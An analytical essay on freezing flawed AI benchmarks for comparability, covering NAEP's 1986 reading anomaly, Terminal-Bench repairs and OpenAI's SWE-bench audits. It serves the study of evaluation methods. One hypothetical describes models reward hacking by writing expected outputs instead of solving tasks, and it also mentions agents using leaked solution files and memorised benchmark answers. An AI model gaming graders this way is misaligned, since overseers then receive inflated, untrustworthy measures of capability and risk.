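# When preserving benchmark comparability keeps known vulnerabilities in place

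## What it means to freeze a test, and how a known flaw stays in it

AI developers and outside evaluators track how capable or dangerous models are becoming by giving each new model the same test as the last. When someone finds a flaw in the test, fixing it makes later scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. The people who run the test can instead freeze it, meaning that they keep its questions, scoring and software as they are, but then every later score contains an error they know about.

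Suppose a team has two years of scores from a program that marks each answer right or wrong. An engineer reading old transcripts notices that the program passes some clearly bad answers. If the team makes the program stricter, the next model may score lower than its predecessor even though it is no worse. The team can keep the scores comparable by leaving the program unchanged, but it will then continue to give credit for bad answers.

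Real graders have this fault. *Faster and Better?* (2026), an audit of robot control benchmarks, describes a simulated task in which a robot must pick out a drink. The original check passed robots that had not removed the drink in a controlled way. When the auditors required controlled removal, the ordinary control model's score fell from 35% to 31%, and the score of ProbeFlow, a faster variant, from 19% to 9%.

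Repairing a flaw also takes judgement. *Scientific Agents* (2026), a study of prompts for scientific tasks, tested its rule-based grader on 32 invented trick answers, such as hedged guesses, and the standard rules rejected only 16. With three stricter rules added, the grader rejected 31 and still passed 16 of 17 correct answers. But the stricter rules reject any answer that contains a negation or runs past 15 words, and a real model may well phrase a correct answer that way. Somebody has to decide how strict the grader should be, and a team that changes the rules also changes what its scores mean.

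### The parts of a test

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. The harness is the software that gives a model its task and tools and runs the test. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer or action counts as a success. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits the harness into software that runs and records the test and software that lets the model act. Testing an "agent" therefore means testing the model together with the software that lets it act.

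The configuration is everything that the testers hold fixed around the tested system, including software versions, tools, prompts, time limits and safeguards. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, fixes the versions of its tasks, its websites, its own code and the machine images the agents work on, and tells users to compare results only within one release. A baseline is the earlier result, configuration or list of accepted findings (for instance, security warnings that a team has agreed to tolerate) against which the team compares a new result.

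Two scores are comparable if any difference between them comes from the systems and not from the test. A score is valid to the degree that it reflects the ability or risk testers want to measure. Evaluators need both comparability and validity, according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a measurement network of nine countries and the European Union. Under the guidance, testers may adapt their prompts to a model when they want to see its best performance, but they should use the same scoring criteria and graders every time.

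Comparability and accuracy don't guarantee each other. If a grader passes the same bad answers for years, its scores will be comparable but wrong. The trend in those scores is reliable only if the error is the same size for every system, unlike in the drink task, where the lenient check added 4 points to one robot controller's score and 10 to the other's.

### Test flaws, unpatched weaknesses and blind spots

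"Known vulnerability" can mean three different things in this setting, and each needs its own repair.

- A test flaw is a known fault in the measuring instrument. WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks, could mark a correct chart wrong because the name of the saved file contained a different end date, a fault that Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, traced to 56 tasks.
- An unpatched weakness is a known security hole in the tested system or the test environment that a fixed configuration leaves open. A team might keep an old web server in its test environment after the vendor has published a fix, because every earlier model faced that version.
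- A blind spot is a known weakness of the tested system that the fixed test does not probe. A chatbot might give in to a newly published trick for getting round its safeguards while its safety test still contains only last year's tricks.

A test flaw makes the score misleading, and the remedy is to correct the test. An unpatched weakness can let an attacker, or the tested agent itself, into a real machine, so somebody has to patch the software or isolate it. When a test has a blind spot, the score may be accurate for what the test covers, but people may assume it measures more than that. The test then needs new questions, because correcting the existing ones won't fill the gap.

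One fault can belong to more than one group. NAAIMES warns of models that find solution files left in the testing environment. A security hole that lets an agent reach such files is an unpatched weakness, and it is also a test flaw if the grader counts the copied answer as a success.

### What pushes a team to freeze

If the team with the lenient grader corrects it, the team must also re-score the old answers to keep its chart. Teams do not always have those answers. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a method for building agent benchmarks, had not stored the code that agents wrote during construction. To re-score one set of models in October 2026, it had to run them again on 56 tasks.

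Stored answers help only if the new grader reads them correctly. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-graded saved files from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using the benchmark's own command for this. For four files, the command misread how the original test had run and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. Their scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The command gave warnings about single steps but raised no error, and it printed the new scores as if they were ordinary results.

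If the old models' answers are gone, the team has to run those models again, and they may no longer be available. When Styles and Miller returned to WorkBench after two years, almost all the available models were new. They could still test GPT-4, the best performer of 2024, which scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. They attribute the whole gain to the fairer test. The original paper had reported 43% for GPT-4 on the old version, using an older harness. Styles and Miller decided that scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable, and they trust only comparisons between models run on the new version.

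Running a test also costs money, and the amount varies widely. Styles and Miller put their most expensive model at about 36 cents a task, or roughly $245 for all 690 tasks, a small expense for most companies. Longer tests can cost much more. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. For one experiment they gave agents up to 32 times the usual time limit, and because of the cost they could include only some of the 19 agents in their study.

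Rules also depend on old scores. A company may require extra safeguards before releasing any model above a certain score, and a new grader can push an unchanged model over that threshold. In *Benchmark Factory*, a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher. The thresholds there apply to benchmark quality rather than model release, but the problem is the same. *Benchmark Factory* says that thresholds need recalibration whenever the grader changes, "which is why it is frozen with the benchmark".

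A team that corrects its own copy of a shared test can no longer compare its results directly with those of other companies and laboratories. Researchers who build image generators have had this problem for years with FID, a measure that uses one particular neural network to compare generated images with reference images. *pytorch-fid 0.3.0*, a reimplementation, keeps that network exactly as it was in the original, but its documentation still recommends the original program for scores that must be exactly comparable with other papers. Code that copies the network preserves even a step that a programmer's comment describes as a likely error.

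Correcting the shared test for everybody avoids that problem but creates another, because the ranking may change. Liu found that a correct and announced fix to τ²-bench's banking tasks moved one model, Gemini 3 Flash, from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Buchanan and colleagues call an audit as large as theirs "dangerous" because a changed ranking may force people to revisit their earlier claims about which agent is better. Companies have made some of those claims in public. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) argue that AI laboratories have little reason to retire a test that shows their models as superior, and that changing tests disrupts leaderboards, undermines earlier claims and complicates public messaging. They add that the people who built a benchmark may defend it to protect their own work and reputation. Their argument about incentives is reasonable,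 but it doesn't document what any team decided.

A developer that finds a fault in a test just after its own model has done badly on it will look self-serving, even when the fault is real. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, published its own corrected edition of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Two facts give some reassurance about its corrections. Z.ai reported that repairs to the environment alone shifted the score of Claude Opus 4.5, a competitor's model, by 5.5 points, and Buchanan and colleagues later repaired the 11 tasks that Z.ai had flagged, among other defects. A developer without such outside support may also prefer to leave the test alone.

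### What freezing protects

The best case for freezing a test comes from American schools. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the United States, and in 1986 its reading scores for 9- and 17-year-olds fell steeply compared with 1984. *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that, after further testing in 1988, investigators concluded that reading had slipped only slightly and that most of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context. Their report ended with the rule "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

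The 1986 change had looked harmless, but it produced results that could have been mistaken for a national decline in reading. Zwick (1992) wrote that NAEP afterwards became much more cautious, even about changes that seemed minor. A team that repairs a grader runs the same risk, because it may not know what else the repair changed.

Freezing a safety test before running it also prevents a developer from changing the test to remove a bad result. This is much like preregistration (settling the method before collecting the data), which NAAIMES counts as best practice. A frozen version also lets outsiders check old claims. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons to AI agents, never alters the version behind its published results and puts corrections into a new release, so that an update cannot silently change what the published numbers mean.

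Under that arrangement, freezing a test does not prevent its repair, but problems arise when people keep using the old version to support new claims. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an analysis of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined. A team could give those questions to every model for years under identical conditions and get comparable scores that were a poor measure of what the models knew about virology.

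A test can also change when nobody edits it. Of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, 12 had broken because something outside them changed, such as a software package or a web page. Testers can prevent this by sealing the environment, but then they are measuring work in an environment that is out of date. Buchanan and colleagues describe this as trading fidelity for reproducibility.

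### Telling comparability from cost and neglect

The continued use of a flawed test does not show why it was kept. The best evidence of motive is a statement in which the people who decided to keep the test identify the flaw and give comparability as their reason. Such statements are rare, perhaps because the practices that would produce them are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from NIST, the American standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

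*Benchmark Factory* states the motive for freezing its grader, but nobody has shown that the grader is faulty. The closest example of maintainers stating both a known flaw and a reason for keeping it is a set of simulated robots on which researchers test learning algorithms. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists the bugs that version 5 removed. For example, some robots had earned a reward for being "healthy" when they were not, and a penalty for contact had always been zero. The Farama Foundation recommends version 5 for having the fewest bugs and labels versions 2 to 4 "Maintained for reproducibility". It keeps these older versions available despite their known flaws, but does not ask anyone to use them for new work.

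NAEP shows that decisions within one project can have different motives. When its managers redesigned the assessment in 1984, they kept a reduced version of the old one running beside it "In order to maintain comparability", according to Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*. The old series still rested on learning objectives from the 1970s. (The 1970 list for 17-year-olds had included slide-rule computation.) But officials twice postponed the round planned for 2016 mainly because of money, not comparability.

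When nobody has said why a flaw was left in a test, the team's conduct can make one explanation more plausible than another. A team held back by cost should still make cheap repairs, such as running a corrected grader over stored answers. A team that neglects its test tends to leave reports of faults unanswered. In early November 2026, for example, the maintainers of τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, had not replied to a report Liu had sent them two months earlier. A team that lacks access to old models would probably still correct the test and warn readers about the old scores, as Styles and Miller did. A developer seeking commercial advantage would fix the faults that hurt its own models and tolerate the ones that help. The most likely explanation is a wish to keep scores comparable when a team knows about the flaw, could remove it cheaply, has removed it from its newer tests, and still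 tests new models on the old version.

By that standard, the uncorrected scores on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public table of agent results, are probably not a case of deliberate freezing. In September 2026 Liu reported three faults to the maintainers. In one of them, the grader had never examined about half of one agent's attempts on an airline benchmark, and the table recorded those attempts as failures. The maintainers reproduced all three faults within five weeks and posted notes beside the scores, but they had not changed the scores by early November. In one note they say that the affected rows are not directly comparable with a rival agent's rows, a warning they would be unlikely to post if they were keeping the scores for comparability. The project had archived its code in July, before the report arrived, so the scores more likely stayed because the project was at the end of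 its active life, though Liu quotes no reason from the maintainers.

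## When a constant flaw cancels out of a trend and when it distorts it

A team that keeps a known flaw in its test can defend the choice with a subtraction. Each system's score is its true value plus an error. If the error is the same for two systems, A and B, it disappears from the difference between their scores:

score of B − score of A = (true B + error) − (true A + error) = true B − true A

A constant error cancels out when a team compares two scores, even if the team doesn't know the error exists. Suppose a lenient grader adds 6 points to every score. Two models that truly solve 50% and 52% of the tasks will score 56% and 58%, so the measured gain of 2 points is correct. If an engineer repairs the grader between the two tests, the scores will be 56% and 52%, and the better model will look 4 points worse. A team that only wants to know how fast models are improving would have done better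 to leave the grader alone.

This works only if the error is the same for every system tested. Otherwise, the measured change between two systems is wrong by the difference between their errors. An identical test can still produce different errors. A rule that rejects answers longer than 15 words, like the one in *Scientific Agents*, applies to every model but lowers the scores of verbose models more than those of terse ones. Even a grader that passes every answer on 6% of the tasks adds the same 6 points to each model's score only if no model could have solved any of those tasks honestly. A model that could have solved half of them gains only 3 points.

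If a flaw adds the same error to every model's score, the trend and the ranking are right but the scores themselves are wrong. This matters when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, such as a rule that any model scoring above 50% needs extra safeguards. It matters much less when the rule compares a new model with an old one on the same test, because the error cancels. If the error differs between models, the trend is wrong too. The ranking also changes if the flaw raises the weaker model's score more than the stronger one's, by a margin larger than the true gap between them.

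Even when the errors are equal, they cancel only from differences in points, and ratios are still distorted. Suppose a grader adds 5 points to the scores of two models that truly succeed 85% and 94% of the time. They score 90% and 99%, and the measured gain of 9 points is correct. But a safety team may prefer to compare failure rates as a ratio. The true failure rate fell from 15% to 6%, a factor of 2.5, while the measured rate fell from 10% to 1%, a factor of ten.

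The choice of scale has caused problems in education too. Stedman (2009), in *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment*, describes a commercial reading test on which American 12th-graders lost a full grade level during the 1970s, although their share of correct answers fell only from 72% to 68%. *A New Approach to Avoiding Problems of Scale in Interpreting Trends* (1988) warns that survey results become riskier to interpret when nothing determines which scale to use.

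### Three invented cases

Suppose a share b of a benchmark's tasks are broken and reject every answer, right or wrong, and that these tasks are neither easier nor harder than the rest. A model with a true success rate of p then scores (1 − b)p. With b = 0.3, a true rise from 50% to 90% appears as a rise from 35% to 63%.

Although the flaw is constant, the error grows from 15 points to 27 because the better model has more correct answers to lose. The chart shows the right direction and ranks the models correctly, but it shows a gain of 28 points instead of the true 40. The ratio of the scores is right (63 is 1.8 times 35, as 90 is 1.8 times 50), so a team that knows b can divide every score by 0.7 to recover the true values.

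A team that does not know b could make two serious mistakes. No model can score above 70% on this test, so the team could mistake a plateau just below that line for a slowdown in AI progress when the models had solved nearly all the working tasks. The team could also fail to apply safeguards to a model that can solve 70% of the working tasks, because the model would score 49% and the rule requires safeguards only above 50%.

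**A grader that models can fool.** Now suppose that a share g of the tasks have a loophole that lets a model pass without solving them, for instance by writing the expected output into a file instead of computing it. Researchers call this reward hacking. If the model uses the loophole in a share e of the tasks that have one and that it fails to solve honestly, its score is p + g(1 − p)e.

Suppose g is 0.2. An older model truly solves 50% of the tasks and never uses the loophole, so it scores 50%. A newer model truly solves 60% and uses the loophole nine times out of ten when it fails, so it scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 67.2%. The measured gain is 17.2 points, although the true gain is 10.

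The test did not change between the two runs. The loophole was there from the start, but it did not affect scores until a model began to use it. Now it can also change the ranking, since a rival that solves 65% of the tasks without the loophole scores below the newer model. It can also reverse a trend. If true ability had fallen from 60% to 55% while use of the loophole rose from zero to nine times in ten, the score would have risen from 60% to 63.1%.

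The loophole would distort the measured gain even if models used it equally often. If both original models had used it nine times in ten, they would have scored 59% and 67.2%, and the measured gain of 8.2 points would have been too small.

The team cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the gain comes from hacking, but it can set limits on the true success rates. If it knows that g is 0.2 and knows nothing about e, the formula puts the newer model's true success rate between 59% and 67.2%, and the older one's between 37.5% and 50%. The newer model must therefore be better by at least 9 points, and possibly by almost 30. This shows that the models are improving, but to find out how fast, somebody has to read the transcripts and count the hacks.

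A test that uses a fixed list of attacks can mislead even when every task works and the grader makes no mistakes. Suppose testers try the same jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safeguards) on each new model, and the success rate falls from 20% on the old model to 2% on the new one. In this example, skilled attackers who write new prompts for each model succeed 60% of the time against the old model and 55% against the new one.

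The list leaves out new attacks, so its success rates are too low as estimates of how often attacks succeed in general, by 40 points for the first score and 53 for the second. The extra 13 points of error account for most of the apparent 18-point improvement. The relative difference is even larger, since success with the list fell by nine-tenths and success with new attacks fell by only a twelfth.

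The error grows because developers can learn which prompts are on the list, or on similar lists, and train their models to refuse them. New attacks avoid that problem but are harder to keep comparable, since the attackers must bring the same skill and effort each time. Teaching to the test can similarly inflate school scores. Stedman notes that in the 1970s pupils did better on questions that NAEP, the American school survey, had already released, and argues that more publicity could make NAEP a poorer measure of trends.

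### The reading anomaly of 1986

In all three cases the error changes with the systems even though the test stays the same. NAEP's 1986 reading results show how much error can arise when the test itself changes.

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which had taken over the survey in 1983, changed several things at once. Messick (1985), in *The 1986 NAEP Design*, listed a new definition of each age group, a single testing period in spring instead of three across the school year, and the inclusion of four subjects. Questions also appeared in different places in the booklets, next to different questions.

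ETS scored the survey with item response theory, a statistical model that estimates ability from answers to questions of known difficulty. The model assumes that a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on the pupil's ability and the question's own properties, so position in the booklet, surrounding questions and time pressure should make no difference. NAEP's technical note *Context Effects* (2008) concedes that they always make some difference. The practical question is whether the effect is small enough to ignore.

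In 1986 it was not. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, the first technical report, by Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), described an apparent fall among 9- and 17-year-olds, steeper among the 17-year-olds, and a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, did not believe the fall. If the drops were real, he told Rothman (1988), in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts*, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". Test publishers and state officials had seen nothing similar, and NAEP's results in other subjects looked normal.

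Investigators examined the sampling, the statistics and the question types. They even considered the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which happened on a day when pupils were taking the test. Lapointe called all of these "blind alleys".

The Education Department then appointed a panel of 15 outside experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that the panel found pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The panel also found that the gap between strong and weak readers had grown much wider, which the ETS review had missed because it focused on averages. The majority concluded that the changes to the test had probably hurt weaker pupils most. If so, the error depended on who was taking the test, so subtraction could not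 remove it.

The panel also raised the possibility that the 1984 scores had been too high. Stiffer graduation rules introduced in 1983 may have led more weak students to drop out for a time, which would have raised the average of the 17-year-olds still in school. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She thought the declines were real and blamed changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics. Haertel replied that curricula do not change that fast.

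An experiment in 1988 largely settled the matter. NAEP gave the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test to samples of pupils. Pupils tested in the same year should read equally well on average whichever version they take, so a gap between the two sets of scores measures the effect of the version. Investigators could then subtract that effect from the apparent change between 1984 and 1986.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) gives the full account. According to Rothman's summary, there was a slight real decline at all three ages, so Chall was right that there had been one, but pupils were back at their 1984 level by 1988.

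The 13-year-olds' uncorrected scores had risen slightly, but according to the experiment their reading had got slightly worse. The new version must have raised their scores while lowering those of the younger and older pupils, so a single correction for the whole survey would have been wrong for every age.

NAEP faced the same problem in 2004, when it modernised its long-running trend test and ran the old and new procedures side by side. Haertel reports that the average reading score of 9-year-olds was 3 points lower under the new procedures. The gap was 1 point at the 90th percentile and 7 points at the 10th. Part of the reason was that the new rules excluded fewer pupils with disabilities, so the two procedures tested slightly different populations. NAEP started a new trend line instead of subtracting 3 points from every score.

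The 1990 report still described the results as "not fully understood", and officials never published the 1986 scores. The line in the National Center for Education Statistics' reading trend chart goes directly from 1984 to 1988.

Albert Beaton's well-known rule from that report is that nobody measuring change should change the measure, but he wrote in the next sentence, "Precise implementation of this dictum is, of course, impossible in actual practice." He pointed out that NAEP had been rearranging and reformatting its questions for as long as it had measured trends. The report advised changing slowly and using new questions for long-range trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. ETS's next contract also required extensive field tests of any new design.

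*Context Effects* draws a stricter lesson for measuring small changes over time, that questions should appear in identical booklets with identical timing and conditions. National reading scores move by a few points in a decade, so a modest effect of layout can be larger than the real change. When scores on an AI benchmark rise by 40 points in a year, it would take a much larger disturbance to mislead anyone about the direction of the trend, but a small one could still change which of two leading models a point apart ranks higher.

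### When the same question stops measuring the same thing

Keeping the test identical prevents a repeat of 1986, but it does not ensure that a question means the same thing every year. A trend needs what testing specialists call measurement invariance, which means that two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whatever group they belong to and whenever they take the test. A question has drifted if it becomes easier or harder for people whose ability has not changed.

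In *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, Kolen retells Zwick's example of a question about acid rain that pupils answered on NAEP's science test in 1978, 1982, 1986 and 1988. The question became easier, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because pupils had learned more science. The wording stayed the same, but by the end the question partly measured exposure to the news. A question can also become harder when its content becomes dated and pupils who know the subject have trouble with it.

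Benchmark questions for language models drift much as the acid rain question did. Once people discuss a question and its answer on web pages, those pages can enter a newer model's training data. This contamination makes the question easier for the newer model than for an older one of the same ability. The error then depends on the model, so it no longer cancels in the subtraction, even though the question's wording is unchanged.

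NAEP's experience suggests that drift builds up. Through the 1990s its managers left the trend test almost untouched to preserve the survey's ability to measure change. Haertel calls the result "cumulative obsolescence" and judges, without estimating the damage, that it may have weakened that ability. The science trend test was the worst case. Stedman observes that it dated from before DNA testing and the Hubble Space Telescope, and the survey's governing board left it out of the 2004 round mainly because so much of the content was out of date.

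The series also changed over time. The number of shared questions that tied 17-year-olds' reading scores to earlier rounds was 71 in 1980, 53 in 1984 and 87 in 1988, according to a count by Stedman that Haertel cites. The objectives behind the questions had shifted during the 1970s. Yet in 2005 the US Education Secretary, Margaret Spellings, described the series as using the same exact test for more than 30 years.

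A trend test can avoid drift altogether and still miss changes that people want to know about. Haertel describes a 2006 study in which Dickinson and colleagues compared the trend questions with NAEP's main assessment, which its managers had kept up to date with the curriculum. The main assessment more often required complex thinking and covered material that the trend test left out. Pupils could have improved at that material for years without any effect on the trend, just as a model can become more vulnerable to new attacks while its score on an old list of attacks improves.

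In 1983, the British statistician Harvey Goldstein doubted that absolute trends were worth measuring, because over a long enough period some questions become easier and others harder, and it is difficult to separate those changes from changes in ability. He preferred to follow comparisons between groups, such as whether the gap between boys and girls in science was narrowing. The equivalent in AI would be to report only how models tested at the same time compare with one another.

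Kolen's figures suggest that group comparisons are not safe either. In 1996 NAEP gave both its trend test and its main test in science. To compare the two scales, Kolen expressed the gap between the sexes in units of half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. At the median, 13-year-old boys led girls by 0.34 units on the trend test, while eighth-grade boys led by 0.13 on the main test. The trend test's greater share of multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, switching from the trend test to the main test would have removed much of the measured gender gap.

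NAEP did not follow Goldstein, and its advisers are still torn between revising the test and keeping it the same. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) holds that the content will go out of date unless it is revised, but also that "to measure change, assessments must stay the same". Its solution is a policy of continual small revisions.

At each round, NAEP's analysts check whether every question still works as it did before, and they drop those whose estimated difficulty has shifted a great deal. They can also keep such a question but treat it as new, as they did with 3 of the 195 reading questions in 1994. Kolen warns that it can still be hard to separate a real change in ability from a change in the questions.

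The check compares each question with the others, so it can detect one whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest. If all the questions become easier together because teachers or AI developers have learned to prepare for that style of question, the check will miss the change, and the scores will look the same as if ability had risen. To tell better preparation from higher ability, a team needs evidence from outside the frozen test, such as results on new questions about the same subject.

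## Experiments that repaired a benchmark and scored the same models again

A team can measure how much a flaw affects scores by repairing a copy of the benchmark and scoring the same models on both versions. Any change in scores then comes from the repair or from chance. An audit usually takes less work, because reviewers only read the tasks and count the faulty ones. It can show how many tasks need repair and what is wrong with them, but not how far scores or rankings would move, because that depends on how many models were marked wrongly on the faulty tasks, and which ones. Re-scoring measures that movement, although someone still has to check that the repairs are correct.

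### Terminal-Bench before and after repair

Buchanan and colleagues repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0, released the result as version 2.1, and scored the same models again. Each of the benchmark's 89 tasks gives an agent an instruction, a computer environment and limits on time, memory and processors, and a test program grades the result. Before release, people and language models had reviewed the tasks, and testers had looked for ways to cheat. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months.

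Buchanan and colleagues used three AI agents to sort through the evidence. The first gathered each task's files, records of earlier attempts and public complaints. The second decided whether the task was faulty and proposed a repair. The third ran the reference solution (an answer known to be correct), challenged the second agent's verdict and looked for missing evidence. The maintainers decided which proposed changes to accept.

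The maintainers changed 28 tasks. In 16, the test did not match the instruction. One test, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction had not mentioned. Outside changes had broken 12 tasks, and eight had settings or resource limits that could make a correct solution fail. Some tasks had two of these faults.

When an instruction and a test disagree, a maintainer can change either one. In its earlier edition, Z.ai changed the instruction to state what the test checked. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, because telling the agent what the test checks gives away part of the answer. They kept Z.ai's repair on only four of the 11 tasks that both teams corrected. Two careful teams can therefore repair the same flaw and produce tasks of different difficulty.

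Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on both versions. (Some models appear more than once, in different harnesses.) The straight line that best fits the results is

new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score

By this formula, an agent that scored 50% on the old version should score 54.1% on the new one, and an agent that scored 70% should score 74.9%. The gain is 4 or 5 points over most of the range, so on average the flaws lowered scores by a nearly constant amount and barely affected the trend. If a team had kept version 2.0 while the typical score rose from 50% to 70%, it would have measured 20 points of progress instead of 20.8.

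Not all agents followed the line, and some scores moved by as much as 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness finished more than 7 points above the line and climbed three places, while GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex harness finished below it. The repair changed the gap between those two agents by roughly 7 points or more, which is enough to reverse many comparisons between leading models.

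The ranking as a whole changed little. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, it depends on the number of places d that each of n agents moves:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) / (n³ − n)

The rank correlation between the 19 agents' scores before and after the repair was 0.958, and resampling the tasks gave a range from 0.88 to 0.98. This correlation corresponds to a typical move of about 1.6 places (the square root of the average squared change in rank). No agent moved more than three places.

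Most of the gain came from five tasks, whose average pass rates rose from 15% or less to more than 50%. One went from 5% to 80%. The old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions to these tasks. The five repairs raised the average score across all 89 tasks by about 3.4 points, and the other 23 together added less than one.

Pass rates fell on ten of the repaired tasks. The largest fall, from 53% to 37%, was in a task where a broken build had left the test without a correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. Some of the smaller falls are probably due to chance. In one task the maintainers repaired only the reference solution, which should not affect agents, but the pass rate still fell from 75% to 68%.

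The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40% on version 2.0, did worse on the new version. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard and only two were easy. Making a hard task solvable does little for an agent that rarely solves hard tasks, and the weakest agents often ran out of time. They could still lose credit where tests had become stricter, although chance may explain some of the loss. Version 2.0 had therefore understated the gap between the weakest agents and the best, much as the formula for broken tasks predicts.

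Fixed time limits keep scores comparable, but they also make those scores depend partly on speed, even on tasks that work properly. More than half of the failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the agents had up to 32 times as long, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5.

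The audit workflow was useful for finding faults but far from complete. It flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that the maintainers repaired, for a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4%. But the workflow had helped to choose the repairs, so Buchanan and colleagues warn that these figures measure agreement with the finished release, not independent discovery of defects.

Better evidence came from 34 tasks chosen at random from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. The workflow flagged 14 of these tasks, and people who reviewed all 34 confirmed 12 of the 14. The reviewers also found faults the workflow had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

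### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems taken from open-source Python projects. A model is given a description of the problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests, which are taken largely from the human's fix. The benchmark was already a cleaned version of the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems from the original before releasing the 500 in August 2024.

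By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They concluded that 59.4% of the problems had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

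The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not include.

The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to all 500 problems, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 tended to fail, and impossible problems are overrepresented among those. The 16.4% isn't the full rate either, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems. An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that accept bad solutions, since those tests produce passes.

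*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected test of questions about long documents, acknowledges the same limit. It looked for errors among questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly. The paper calls this method efficient but says that only a random audit could establish the error rate of the whole set.

Some tests in SWE-bench Verified were too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, improved the program that reads the results, and applied both to solutions that agents had already submitted. It found 169 solutions that had wrongly passed. The top two agents, Amazon's at 55% and devlo at 54.2%, both fell to 53.6% and tied for first place. Rankings changed for 24.4% of the entries on the leaderboard and 40.9% of those on SWE-bench Lite, a related set. These repairs lowered scores, while repairs to Terminal-Bench had mostly raised them, so a team can't assume that flawed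 tests always bias scores in the same direction.

OpenAI also checked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per problem and varied its approach to draw out what the models had memorized. All three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. In the example OpenAI published, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

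The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but not how much this raised their scores. A rough estimate is 6.2 points, the value of the 31 problems that GPT-5.2 solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. That is slightly more than the best score had gained in six months. In one of these problems, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 by guessing rather than from memory, and contamination may also have helped it with ordinary problems, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

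OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which its check had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

### How models could pass 80% of a test that was 30% broken

OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in mid-June 2026, so OpenAI's second audit came after that.

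In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them. In one review, AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave a count of 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five human engineers reviewed each flagged task, and the count was 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Because the filter had covered all the tasks, this estimate comes closer to a rate for the whole benchmark than the first audit did, although neither review would catch a fault that the filter had missed.

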